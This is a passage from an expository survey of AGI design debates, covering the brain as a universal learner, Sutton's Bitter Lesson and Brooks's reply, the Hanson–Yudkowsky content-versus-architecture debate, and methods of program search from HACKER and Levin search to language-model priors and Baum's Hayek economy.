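
The brain is a general intelligence that runs on about 20 watts, so its design is relevant to building an artificial one. In a 2015 essay, Jacob Cannell argued that the brain is a universal learning machine. He was arguing against "evolved modularity", the thesis, made influential by the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that natural selection equipped the mind with many specialised mechanisms. In Cannell's view, evolution provided a way of learning, a source of rewards, a rough starting layout and a few basic reflexes, and experience produced nearly everything else.

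Cannell's best evidence concerns the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. In experiments on newborn ferrets, researchers redirected nerve signals from the eyes to the region that normally handles hearing, and that region learned to process images. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which their visual cortex helps process. Cannell concluded that cortical regions don't start out with complex circuits for one particular task. If so, someone building an AGI could copy the brain's learning system instead of the adult mind's many skills.

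Critics pointed out that rewired regions work less well than normal ones. The same functions also appear in the same places in nearly everyone, and damage to one place can cause a lasting and very specific disability, such as an inability to recognise faces. Cannell replied that the visual cortex may be visual simply because it is nearest the visual input, and that an injury destroys a learned skill as surely as an inborn one. These are good answers, but they show only that both theories can explain the facts. Newborn animals are harder for him to explain, because many mammals are capable of complex behaviour almost from birth, with little time to learn it. Cannell can say that they have more inborn circuitry than humans do, but then the amount of it becomes a matter of degree.

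The ferret experiments also moved signals from one part of the cortex to another, so they provide little evidence about the older structures underneath. According to Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a mostly hardwired "steering subsystem", which supplies the goals and rewards that shape the learning. If Byrnes is right, builders could leave most skills to a general learner but would still have to design the steering subsystem.

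Somebody would also have to find the learning rule, and evolution found the brain's only through an enormous search. The brain is good evidence that an efficient general learner can exist, but not that people can find one with little effort.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), argued from the history of AI instead. His short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) has roughly these premises:

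- Researchers often build their own knowledge of a domain into their systems, and this helps at first.
- Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a great deal more of it becomes available within slightly longer than a typical research project.
- Systems built on human knowledge stop improving, and their complexity makes it harder to use the extra computing power.
- Search and learning continue to improve as computing power grows.

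He concludes that general methods based on search and learning eventually outperform the alternatives by a large margin, and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering knowledge. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers spent years encoding what people know about the subject, but methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation later outperformed their systems.

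The chess example fits the lesson only partly. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive search. But *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2002), a paper by its designers, also describes an opening book that grandmasters helped prepare and a scoring function that recognised about 8,000 patterns. AlphaZero fits the lesson much better. In 2017 this DeepMind system learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with no knowledge of the games beyond their rules.

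Sutton's examples also come from fields where data are plentiful and results are easy to score, which helps general methods. A program can play millions of games and record who won each one, and speech and images come in large collections that people have already labelled. The lesson is less certain to hold where data are scarce or results are hard to score.

Computing has become cheaper, as Sutton says, but this accounts for less of the growth in available computing power than he suggests. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with Hutter among its authors, estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that rate, the same money buys about 3.4 times as much computing power at the end of a three-year project as at the start. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade.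 On a logarithmic scale, more than two-thirds of the combined growth came from higher spending. General methods benefited from this, but spending can't grow at that rate indefinitely.

Sutton also thinks researchers keep making the same mistake because building in knowledge is personally satisfying. He says the chess researchers who lost to brute-force search were "not good losers". He supports this social explanation with anecdotes. He also mentions a more practical reason, which is that if the available computing power hardly changes during a project, using human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. For someone on a three-year grant, that may be the right choice.

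In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won ImageNet, the main image-recognition contest, by a wide margin, and within about two years nearly all the entrants were using similar networks. Such a quick switch is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers clung to hand-built features because they enjoyed building them, though this is only a rough test. Yudkowsky had complained of almost the opposite, that researchers were too fond of simple techniques. The evidence is thin, but attachment to one's own approach seems common on every side. Neural network researchers kept to theirs through long periods of disappointing results, and turned out to be right. The argument from cheaper computing doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

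### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered within days, in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that the successes Sutton celebrated still required a lot of human ingenuity, which had moved to other parts of the system. His main example was image recognition. A convolutional network can recognise a cat in any corner of a picture because people designed it to apply the same small filters across the whole image, not because it learned to do so. People also choose, collect and label the training images. Brooks wanted to count everything a solution requires, including the ingenuity, the data and the electricity.

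He thought that making a network learn this structure for itself would enormously increase the computation required. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues soon tried something close to that in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They cut images into patches and fed them to a transformer, a type of network originally designed for text, which has much less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network. The transformer did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images, but matched or beat them when trained on 300 million.

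So this piece of design was a substitute for data, much as Sutton would have predicted. Brooks's accounting point still holds, however, because people had to collect the 300 million images and invent the transformer. The kind of thing people design has changed. The same transformer layout works for text and pictures, while a hand-written rule about edges or phonemes is useful for at most one of them.

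### Content or architecture

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about a similar question in late 2008, on a blog they both wrote for. They mainly disagreed about whether a single AI project could suddenly outpace the rest of the world. That depends partly on where ability comes from. If a few insights about architecture are enough, one team might find them and leap ahead, but if a mind needs a huge stock of facts, skills and small tools, progress will probably come in many pieces from many people.

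Yudkowsky argued that a modest change in brain design must have had a very large effect, because humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees even though the two species have similar brains and only a few million years of evolution separate them. Hanson thought humans were set apart by their ability to share and accumulate what they had learned. Comparing humans with chimpanzees doesn't settle much, because a small change in the brain could have mattered by making culture possible.

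Hanson's favourite example was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Its staff write common-sense knowledge by hand in a formal language, so that a program can reason with it. According to the project description that Wang quotes, Cyc was to contain at least a million facts, on everything from weather to money. Lenat believed that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, so people would have to enter knowledge until the system knew enough to read and learn for itself.

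In *I Heart CYC* (2008), Hanson called this a reasonable view. He complained that AI researchers were too comfortable starting every project from scratch, and he admired the size and integration of what Lenat's team had collected. He allowed that other architectures might well turn out better than Cyc's, but if knowing a lot matters as much as Lenat thought, he argued, people running serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky objected that an entry containing the word "bird" means something to the person who typed it, but the program has only a label linked to other labels.

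Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the subject in 2017, after AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, had surpassed earlier Go programs without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, since the program played better without centuries of accumulated Go knowledge. Hanson's reply, which was fair in 2017, was that one simple tool may be enough for a narrow task, but a general intelligence could still need a great many.

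### Where language models leave the argument

A large language model is a much broader test than Go. Its makers train a transformer to predict the next piece of text in a large part of what people have put on the internet, then train it further on human judgements and on tasks with checkable answers. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements of AI systems, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. People still write the harnesses around such models, but nobody wrote separate modules for fluid dynamics and for code.

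Sutton and Yudkowsky were right about hand-written knowledge, and Lenat was wrong. Yuxi Liu's history *Cyc* (2025) estimates that the project took about 2,000 person-years to produce some 30 million entries. Language models learned a far wider range of common sense from text, without anyone first entering the basics by hand. Hanson had expected serious projects to import Cyc, but the developers of language models didn't need to.

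Hanson's view holds up better on content in general. A transformer can do nothing useful without training data, which is the work of an enormous number of people. He also seems right about how progress happens. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about a factor of three each year, mostly because of many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. The transformer itself still supports Yudkowsky's view, since it is a compact and very general design. Neither side emphasised in 2008 that a simple architecture could absorb content in bulk, and this possibility makes the choice between the two views look less stark.

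The results are awkward for Yudkowsky's earlier case against "physics envy", though. A trained network may well contain specialised parts, but training produced them.

Hutter's theory offers a possible explanation for why prediction achieves so much. To predict varied text well, a network has to find compact regularities in it, and Genewein and colleagues suggest viewing training on text prediction as a limited approximation to the universal predictor inside AIXI. They add that AIXI would also require explicit planning. But they concede that the theory wasn't the main driver of modern AI, so this is more an explanation after the fact than a success for AIXI as a design.

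Cannell's conclusion about machines has held up well too. His claim about the brain needs separate evidence, because language models learn differently from children. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words by adolescence, while a large model trains on trillions. Brooks had already complained that people don't need such massive datasets, so something must be missing.

Wang would say that language models lack the ability to learn as they work. Developers usually keep a model's weights fixed while people use it, so what it works out in one conversation doesn't change the network. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long texts and robust planning among the clear practical limits of today's models. NARS revises its beliefs at every step, as Wang designed it to, but nobody has shown it doing so across anything like the range of subjects that a language model covers.

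## How a machine searches for programs, and what the search costs

A machine that writes its own programs has to find them among a vastly larger number that don't work. An alphabet of 128 characters gives about 1.2 × 10^21 strings of ten characters, according to *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025). The early program synthesisers of the 1970s hardly searched this space, because their designers had written down what a programmer would do. Levin search, also from the 1970s, doesn't use that knowledge and needs more computing time as a result. Most later methods try to reduce that time.

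### Programmers' knowledge in place of search

Gerald Sussman's HACKER, built at MIT, wrote programs for stacking toy blocks in a simulated world. Sussman (1973), in *Progress Report*, observes that programmers usually patch a program that almost does the job rather than start from nothing. HACKER likewise began with one small program for putting one block on top of another. A comment in the program listed the conditions for the move: the first block must have nothing on it, and the second must have space for the first.

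Suppose the goal is to put block A on block B, but block C is sitting on A:

1. HACKER runs its program. The simulated hand can't lift a block with something on top, so it returns an error.
2. HACKER goes through the conditions in the comment and finds the one that fails.
3. It looks up a coding trick for meeting conditions of this kind and patches the resulting code into the program.
4. The new code calls for a way to clear a block, which HACKER doesn't have. It writes one from the definition of "clear", producing a loop that moves every block on A to somewhere else.

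The loop also works when whole piles are in the way, so it is more general than the problem required. HACKER finds it with almost no trial and error, because the error message and the comment identify the fault and the trick supplies the repair. Sussman had written all three by hand. He hoped about 50 tricks would cover almost all programming knowledge, so that people would only have to add facts about each new subject.

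Some bugs are harder to trace, such as steps in the wrong order. To build a tower with A on B and B on C, HACKER would follow the order of the request and put A on B first. It would then have to take A off again to lift B. Sussman had worked out how HACKER could detect this mistake and swap the steps, but in January 1973 he had not yet coded this. His thesis that August, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, describes a version of HACKER that keeps its procedures in an "Answer Library" and gets better with practice.

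Douglas Lenat, who later started Cyc, wanted to know whether written-down expertise could produce much longer programs. His *Synthesis of Large Programs from Specific Dialogues* (1975) describes PUP6, a system of about 100 specialist modules. Each module could answer up to 29 standard questions, such as what it does, when it should take control and how to write a more specialised version of itself. When one module needed something done, PUP6 sent the request to all the others and gave control to the most suitable one that responded. To decide what the modules should contain, Lenat simulated a complete conversation between a user and a human programmer, noted the reasoning behind each of the programmer's replies, and wrote modules to reproduce it.

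PUP6 produced three programs in LISP, a language popular in AI research. One learned to name scenes made of blocks, one inferred grammar rules from example strings, and one managed a simple database. The system avoided much search by postponing decisions. The first program, for example, required a choice among three kinds of concept learning. All three begin by dividing examples into classes, so PUP6 wrote that code before prompting the user to choose. An hour or two later the user chose the kind that requires only this step, which completed the program.

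PUP6 was 200 pages long, and the three programs it wrote came to 57 pages, while hand-coded versions took only 11. Lenat warned against reading too much into such ratios, since compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) are also large compared with most of what they produce, and people value them for the range of programs they can handle. But PUP6 lacked that range. Users had to phrase their replies much as the user in the simulated conversation had, and only one person ever used the system successfully. Each new program also required new modules, which only someone familiar with PUP6's internals could add.

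Lenat concluded that the system's main defects seemed inherent in writing large programs from informal conversation. These included its inability to cope with new dialogues, its verbosity and its dependence on a user who makes no mistakes. He still expected that synthesisers would eventually stop growing while the programs they wrote became larger and more complex, because the knowledge needed for programming seemed manageable. PUP6 offers some support, since 39 of its 74 general programming modules contributed to all three programs. But three programs are a small sample, and Lenat had designed most of the modules with the first one in mind.

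### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a search method that needs no knowledge of programming. It works on any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Finding the factors of a large number is one example, because anyone can check an answer by multiplying. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes the method, which has roughly these steps:

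1. Write every possible program as a string of bits, using a code in which no program is the beginning of another.
2. Run all the programs in parallel, giving a program of *l* bits a fraction 2^(−*l*) of the computing time. Each extra bit halves a program's share.
3. Whenever a program produces an answer, check it.
4. Stop at the first correct answer.

The coding rule in the first step ensures that the shares never add up to more than the whole. A real computer can't run infinitely many programs at once, so it works in rounds. In the version in Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, each round has a time limit *T*, and a program of *l* bits may use up to *T* / 2^*l* steps. If no program succeeds, *T* doubles. Very long programs don't get even one step in the early rounds, so the computer can ignore them at first.

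Suppose a program of 3 bits solves the problem in 5 steps. Its share of each round is one eighth, so it needs a round with a limit of at least 40 steps. The limits double from 1, so it succeeds in the round with a limit of 64. The rounds up to and including that one take at most 127 steps in total.

In general, a program that gets 1/2^*l* of the machine takes 2^*l* times as long as it would alone. If it runs in *t* steps, including the time to check its answer, the search takes at most about

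*2^l × t*

steps. Working in rounds multiplies this by less than four. The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so the search balances length against speed. A program that is 10 bits longer than another has to run about 1,000 times faster to be found sooner.

Theorists like this bound because the factor 2^*l* doesn't depend on the size of the problem. Levin search is slower than any method someone might design for a class of problems by only a constant factor, even though it isn't given the method. But the constant can be astronomically large, as Achille and Soatto (2025) observe in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*.

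Consider a program of 40 bits, the length of five characters of ordinary text, that runs for a million steps. The search may take

*2^40 × 10^6 ≈ 10^18 steps*

A computer doing a billion steps a second would need about 35 years. Now suppose the programming language comes with a library of 32 useful pieces, and four of them in the right order do the same job. Picking one piece out of 32 takes 5 bits, so the program is only 20 bits long:

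*2^20 × 10^6 ≈ 10^12 steps*

The same computer would finish in under 20 minutes. But a larger library isn't always better, because with 1,024 pieces each choice takes 10 bits, and the four-piece program again takes 40 bits.

The difficulty is computing power rather than data. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* gives a standard bound on how many examples a search needs if it tries programs in order of length and keeps the first one that fits the examples. For a target program of ten characters, about 570 random examples are enough to be 95 per cent sure that the result is wrong on no more than a tenth of new cases. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the program's length, while the number of candidate programs grows exponentially.

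### The fastest algorithm and its constant

Levin search is of little use when checking an answer takes as long as finding it. Hutter's example is multiplying two large tables of numbers. He designed an algorithm that also covers such cases, as long as someone can state the problem precisely, for example by supplying a slow program that solves it. His algorithm searches through proofs instead of trying out programs on the problem. It runs three processes side by side:

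- The first uses 10 per cent of the computing time to go through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some program always gives the same answers as the original and never exceeds a stated time limit.
- The second, also with 10 per cent, works out what those time limits are for the current input.
- The third uses the remaining 80 per cent to run whichever program has the lowest limit so far.

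Hutter proved that the total time is at most

*5t + d × (time to compute the limit) + c*

Here *t* is the time limit of any program for which a suitable proof exists, and *d* and *c* are constants that depend on the program but not on the input. The factor of 5 is small. If there is a much faster way to multiply tables of numbers, and a proof that it works, then Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times as long as that method on large enough tables, even if no human ever discovers it.

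The main problem is *c*, which covers the search for the proof. If the shortest proof is *m* bits long, Hutter's estimate of *c* is at least 40 × 2^(*m*+1). A proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, would be very short for a formal proof about a program, but *c* would still be more than 10^302 steps. Schmidhuber remarks that constants beyond 2^500, or about 10^150, don't make sense within this universe.

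Hutter's theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit. As they grow, *t* increases and *c* stays the same, so *c* eventually becomes negligible. But this only happens when the task itself takes something like 10^302 steps. For any computation that anyone could run, *c* is nearly all the running time.

Using the algorithm repeatedly doesn't help enough either. Hutter points out that it can save its place in the list of proofs, so it spends the time *c* only once. In the total *S + N × R*, *c* is the search time and *5t* is roughly the time per run. If *t* is a million steps, it would take about 10^296 runs for the total run time to match the search time.

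Hutter acknowledged that the constants seem to rule out a direct implementation, and hoped that better theorem provers would reduce them. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine later applied proof search to a system's own code. Hutter also noted that researchers had used Levin search successfully on "rather difficult machine learning problems", despite its enormous multiplicative factor. Schmidhuber, who had done much of that work, called these toy problems but added that ordinary methods couldn't solve them, so both descriptions may be fair.

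### Reusing earlier solutions

Neither Levin's method nor Hutter's learns from one problem to the next. Ray Solomonoff, who had been estimating search times in much the same way before he met Levin, thought that a good teacher could help. Finding a program takes about *T/P*, where *T* is the program's running time and *P* is the probability that the searcher gives it before the search. Solomonoff called this ratio the "conceptual jump size". He proposed training sequences in which each problem is a small enough jump from the ones before.

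Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size* reports a difficulty with this idea. A training sequence can teach the machine what the trainer already knows, but it is less clear how the machine would learn something nobody knows. It could run short searches on every available piece of data and build its own sequence from the regularities it found, but this would be very slow.

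Schmidhuber's OOPS, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, is a version of Levin search that works through a sequence of tasks. It stores the first program that solves each task. On the next task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful one and half on new programs. The new programs can copy and edit stored code. They can also redirect the rest of the search by changing the probabilities of the instructions that come after them.

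Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 30 disks takes 2^30 − 1 moves, or just over a billion. Searching through sequences of moves is hopeless, but a short program that calls itself can generate the whole solution. Starting from scratch, OOPS still couldn't get beyond three disks within a week on a personal computer.

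Schmidhuber therefore gave it an easier task first: writing a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. In about 0.3 days, OOPS found a program that calls itself and works for any number. It then took roughly three more days to find a ten-instruction program that solves every version of the puzzle up to 30 disks.

This program's first three instructions raise the probability of the instructions in the earlier solution, some of which a self-calling program needs. Its other seven instructions then solve the puzzle. The program doesn't use the earlier solution as a subroutine, which would have been pointless. Schmidhuber estimates that the warm-up made the search about 1,000 times faster, reducing it from several years to a few days.

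Schmidhuber contributed a good deal to this result by choosing the warm-up task, providing the 73 basic instructions and raising the initial probabilities of those he expected to be useful. He calculated that if he had kept only the seven instructions essential to the solution, OOPS could have solved the puzzle with ten disks in under an hour, without any warm-up. A well-chosen language can therefore replace experience, although choosing this one would have required knowing the solution.

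Earlier solutions help only if the next problem resembles the earlier ones. Schmidhuber acknowledges that most pairs of arbitrary problems have nothing in common, but argues that the problems people care about are not arbitrary. A badly chosen sequence of problems can take longer to solve than the final problem alone, and OOPS can't invent a better sequence.

Faster hardware doesn't remove the need for small jumps. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the Sun, working at the limits of physics, might find an additional 200 bits of program within a minute, even if the program had to run for 10^20 steps. He thinks an additional 300 bits would remain out of reach for centuries.

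### Evolving programs

Genetic programming, which dates back at least to work by Nichael Cramer in 1985, uses partial success to guide its search. It starts with a population of random programs and scores each one on the task. The best programs become parents, and the next generation consists of altered copies of them (mutation) and combinations of pieces from two parents (crossover). The process repeats until a program scores well enough.

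A search can be much faster when partly correct guesses earn partial credit. Suppose there is only one correct string of 40 bits. A searcher that learns only whether each guess is right may need 2^40 guesses, or about 10^12. If it also learns how many bits are correct, it can flip one bit at a time, keep the changes that help, and finish after about 40 guesses.

One wrong instruction can spoil a program's entire output, so a program that is nearly right may score no better than a random one. In Schmidhuber's version of the Towers of Hanoi, for example, a program got no reward for a given number of disks until it had moved every disk into place.

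Schmidhuber also criticised the genetic programming of the early 2000s. Most systems didn't allow loops or programs that call themselves, which are the main reason to search for programs. They also didn't learn better ways of making new programs from old ones, because people had fixed the rules for mutation and crossover in advance.

Moshe Looks designed MOSES, the program learner in Goertzel's Novamente and OpenCog, to make program evolution less haphazard. He was concerned that many programs do the same thing despite looking different, and that small changes to a program's text can greatly change its behavior. MOSES therefore rewrites each candidate in a standard, simplified way, called a normal form. For example, "*x* and (*x* or *y*)" is true exactly when *x* is true, so MOSES can replace it with "*x*".

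Removing redundant parts from programs can greatly reduce the search, because the infinitely many logical expressions with two yes-or-no inputs compute only 16 different functions. It also makes it more likely that a small change to a program will cause a small change in its behaviour, which evolution depends on. MOSES then takes a promising program, considers many possible edits to it, and builds a statistical model of which edits work well together.

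Simplifying every candidate takes computing power, and no procedure can recognise all equivalent programs in a general-purpose language. Normal forms also don't reduce the number of distinct functions, which rises from 16 with two yes-or-no inputs to about 1.8 × 10^19 with six. To search among them, MOSES still depends on scores that distinguish a slightly better program from a slightly worse one.

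### Learned guidance and the 1/p rule

A trained model can guide the search before any candidate is scored. If each independent sample has probability *p* of being a correct program, finding one takes 1/*p* samples on average, and about 3/*p* samples give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

A searcher could also try programs from most to least probable. The probabilities add up to one, so no more than 1/*p* programs can have a probability of *p* or higher, and the searcher will reach a program of probability *p* within 1/*p* attempts. Levin search follows the same rule with *p* = 2^(−*l*), the probability of getting a particular *l*-bit program by tossing a coin for each bit.

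The 40-bit program in the earlier example has about one chance in a trillion. If training raises this to one in a thousand, the search needs about 1,000 attempts of a million steps each, or 10^9 steps in total instead of 10^18. This shortens the search as much as cutting the program from 40 bits to 10 would.

Producing the samples also takes computing power. As a rule of thumb, a language model with ten billion weights does about 20 billion arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. If each program is ten tokens long, 1,000 samples take about 2 × 10^14 operations, far more than it takes to run the programs. The blind search still takes about 5,000 times as much computation, if one operation counts as one step.

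A language model can provide this kind of guidance because it assigns a probability to every string of text, including programs. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) gives the model some examples of inputs and outputs and asks for a program that fits them. The probabilities of the model's possible replies then amount to a probability distribution over programs.

The search is also easier because the programs people want are unlike most possible programs. *Instruction and Solution Probabilities as Heuristics for Inductive Programming* (2025) estimates the probability of different programs and finds human code significantly more probable than random code of the same size. A model trained on human code can focus the search on the small region where useful programs tend to be.

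*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) shows that a few guesses may be enough to model how people infer procedures from examples. People had tried to infer 250 procedures for transforming lists. An older model of how they learn these procedures used a specially designed programming language and considered up to 500,000 programs for each new example. The new model matched people's accuracy far better with just five guesses from a neural network. This comparison measures how well each model predicts human performance, including failures, so it doesn't show that five guesses solve more of the tasks than 500,000.

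The 1/*p* rule can mislead if *p* is an average over many tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on one attempt in ten for half of the tasks and one in a billion for the rest. Its average success rate is about 5 per cent, so the rule gives 20 samples per task. With 20 samples, the model will solve most of the first group and almost certainly none of the second. The rule also assumes that an evaluator can recognise a correct program.

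Training raises *p*, and it happens before anyone knows which programs people will ask for. Achille and Soatto describe this kind of learning as spreading out the work of later computation. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the training data share with the solution. This is roughly the number of bits by which knowing the data shortens the description of the solution. Each shared bit can at best halve the search time, so 30 shared bits could make the search about a billion times faster.

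The theorem assumes that a checker is available. With a checker and unlimited computing power, a system could solve every solvable task by brute force without learning anything. Achille and Soatto therefore want researchers to measure success per unit of time or computing, instead of accuracy alone.

If training takes 10^25 operations and saves 10^18 on each 40-bit problem, the savings equal the training compute after ten million such problems. With 60-bit programs, a blind search would take about 10^24 steps per problem, so about ten problems would be enough. In practice, nobody would run a blind search that long. They would hire a programmer, use a smaller model or give up, so the practical saving is smaller than these figures.

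The work done before the search also includes that of the people who wrote the training data. The same training enables the model to translate and answer questions, so there is no obvious way to decide how much of it to count as part of the search for programs.

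## Eric Baum's case against both hand-writing and blind search

In the 2009 paper that sets out his project, Eric Baum argues that programmers can't write a program that understands the world, and that automatic search can't find one unaided. He proposes that people name the program's parts and give examples of what each should do, while the machine searches for the code. The search is much shorter when it starts from what people already know.

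### Understanding and concise code

Baum defines understanding a domain as the ability to quickly produce programs for new problems in it. Most software doesn't meet this definition, because it handles only the situations its programmers planned for. Baum argues that biological evolution does. A single mutation can give a fly a recognisable working part, such as an extra pair of wings or legs where its antennae should be, so evolution searches among meaningful changes rather than random damage.

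Baum's first hypothesis is that understanding comes from concise code. A program much shorter than a list of the answers can't have stored them all, so it must use some structure that the problems share. His example is a limb. If engineers specified the bones, muscles, nerves and blood vessels separately, a change to one bone would require matching changes to everything else. The genome specifies the growth of the bones concisely, and the other tissues grow to fit, so the limb still works if a mutation lengthens a bone.

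A program's conciseness is a good reason to trust it on new examples of the same problem, but a weaker reason to expect it to help produce new programs. The expression *x × x* is about as concise as code gets and correctly squares numbers it was never tested on, but it doesn't help anyone write a sorting routine. Baum's argument requires the concise program to consist of parts that other programs can reuse. Having to solve many different problems with little code encourages reuse but doesn't guarantee it.

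### The arguments against writing it by hand

Baum's most technical argument is that finding concise code is NP-hard in any interesting class of programs. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Baum concludes that people have no better chance of finding concise code by hand than of solving other huge NP-hard problems.

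NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, though, and an engineer needs only one program that is concise enough. In Sokoban, one of Baum's own test problems, the player pushes barrels around a warehouse into storage places. The general problem is NP-hard, and so hard enough to defeat a fast general method, yet people solve Sokoban levels for fun. In *Evolving a compact, concept-based Sokoban solver*, a thesis that Baum co-supervised, Schaul (2005) notes that the levels people find hardest usually fit on grids between 8 by 8 and 20 by 20. These levels can have over 10^100 positions, and a prize-winning general planner failed on a simple level. People manage because they use the structure of the particular level.

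Baum's argument applies to machines as much as to people. He says evolution found concise code anyway, by using massive computing resources. The argument therefore supports only the more modest claim that finding concise code takes a lot of search, which machines do faster than people.

Baum also thinks the mind contains a large number of ingenious modules, each at least as hard to work out as a doctoral dissertation. Working them all out might still be possible, since a thousand modules at five years each would take 5,000 person-years, two and a half times the estimate for Cyc. Baum would reply that some modules may be much harder than a dissertation, and that concise code may be inherently hard to understand. He mentions Terry Winograd, whose program SHRDLU followed English instructions about toy blocks. Winograd later co-wrote a book arguing that nobody could craft a program that understands,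 but one researcher's change of mind is weak evidence.

Baum's point about introspection is stronger. People can't observe how their own modules work, so they can't copy them into code. Engineers can still invent another method, as they did for chess. But in vision, where people recognise a cat without knowing how, trained networks beat the features researchers designed by hand, much as he would have expected.

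### The argument from 10^44 creatures

Baum's case against simulating evolution rests on the estimate that it involved 10^44 creatures, each interacting with the real world in ways that take a lot of computation to simulate. He credits the figure to *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (and consequences)*, a preprint by his former co-author Smith (2006). Baum had put the number at around 10^35, a billion times lower, in his patent application *Method and system for constructing cognitive programs* (2006). Either figure rules out imitating evolution directly. A computer that simulated a billion creatures a second would need about 3 × 10^18 years to simulate 10^35 of them.

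But these figures estimate what evolution used, which may be far more than necessary. Most of the creatures were microbes with no nervous system. A creature's survival also gives very little information about which of its genes helped, whereas a neural network's learning rule can adjust every weight after each batch of examples.

Sokoban again provides a test. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a generic neural network agent trained on the game and found evidence inside the network that it had learned to plan. People designed the network and its training, but the training didn't have to repeat evolution. Language models are a much broader example, although they had the advantage of starting from human text.

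Baum also objected that automatic methods will memorise examples unless something constrains the solution. Large neural networks memorise a good deal, but they also generalise, and nobody restricts them to short programs. One could answer that a language model is still much smaller than the text it learned from. That answer preserves the hypothesis but makes "concise" a rather loose requirement.

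### Named concepts and machine-built modules

Baum's second hypothesis is that people can introspect on the meaning of their modules, though not on the code. Someone who opens Microsoft Word knows why they are opening it and what it should do, but has little idea how it works inside. In the same way, people can name a concept, explain why they are using it and give examples. Baum wanted to collect this information with a computer-aided design tool, which would work roughly as follows:

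1. A person names a concept and supplies examples of it, a set of instructions to build from and a way of scoring candidates.
2. A "module constructor" searches for a program that handles the examples. It could use genetic programming, but Baum preferred a simulated economy.
3. If the search succeeds, the tool adds the module to the instruction set, and both people and later searches can call it by name.
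4. If the search fails, the person can name a simpler concept that would help, supply examples of that, and try again.

The tool would also have a library of what Baum calls "scaffolds", reusable procedures with blanks in them and notes on how to fill each blank, such as which examples to train on or which instructions to allow. The patent application gives a toy example, a scaffold for estimating how many oranges fit in a room. It calls for one program that estimates the oranges in a box and another that estimates the boxes in a room, then multiplies the two estimates. Training examples for these two programs are easier to collect than examples of whole rooms filled with oranges.

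The look-ahead search in chess programs is a more useful scaffold. It takes only a few lines of code and leaves blanks for the possible moves and the method of scoring positions, so a programmer can adapt it to Othello. Baum's companion paper, *Relevance Based Planning*, describes his most ambitious scaffold, a planner that looks for a rough plan in a simulation of the domain and calls on specialised procedures to achieve the subgoals.

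All the modules would act on this simulation. Baum preferred it to logical axioms because a physics simulation can work out what happens when an object falls, even if nobody has written a rule about that object. But somebody has to supply the simulation, which is reasonable for barrels in a warehouse but much harder for a conversation or a lawsuit.

People would also write some of the scaffolds, including ones so complex that Baum thought genetic programming was highly unlikely to discover them. This is a large concession from someone who considered people "simply not competent" to write robust programs for very complex domains. His position makes most sense if he meant that people can describe how to approach a problem but can't write the detailed code that carries out each part.

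### What splitting the search saves

Suppose a program needs 30 steps, and each step can be any of 100 modules. That gives 100^30, or 10^60, candidates. If the program divides into six subprograms of five steps, each subprogram has 100^5, or 10^10, candidates, for a total of 6 × 10^10. A computer testing a million candidates a second would take about 17 hours to search the subprograms, compared with about 3 × 10^46 years for the undivided program.

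The saving depends mainly on being able to test each subprogram alone. If the only available test is whether the whole program works, the searcher has to try every combination of the six parts, which is (10^10)^6, or 10^60 again. Imperfect tests give a smaller saving. If ten candidates pass each test and only one of them is right, a million combinations remain, which is manageable, but if a thousand pass each test, 10^18 remain.

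Somebody also has to know where to divide the program, and the 100 modules have to include the ones it needs. If the parts depend too closely on one another, a subprogram that passes its own test may fail when combined with the rest. People have to supply examples for six concepts instead of one. So part of the saving in computing power comes from extra human labour, although giving examples is usually easier than programming.

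### An economy of programs

Baum's simulated economy is designed to reward useful parts even when nobody has a separate test for them. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) called it Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. The system consists of small programs called agents, each of which has some money. At every turn the system auctions control of the world. Each agent simulates its actions and bids what it estimates the resulting position is worth, up to the money it has. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, acts, and then collects any reward along with the next winner's bid.

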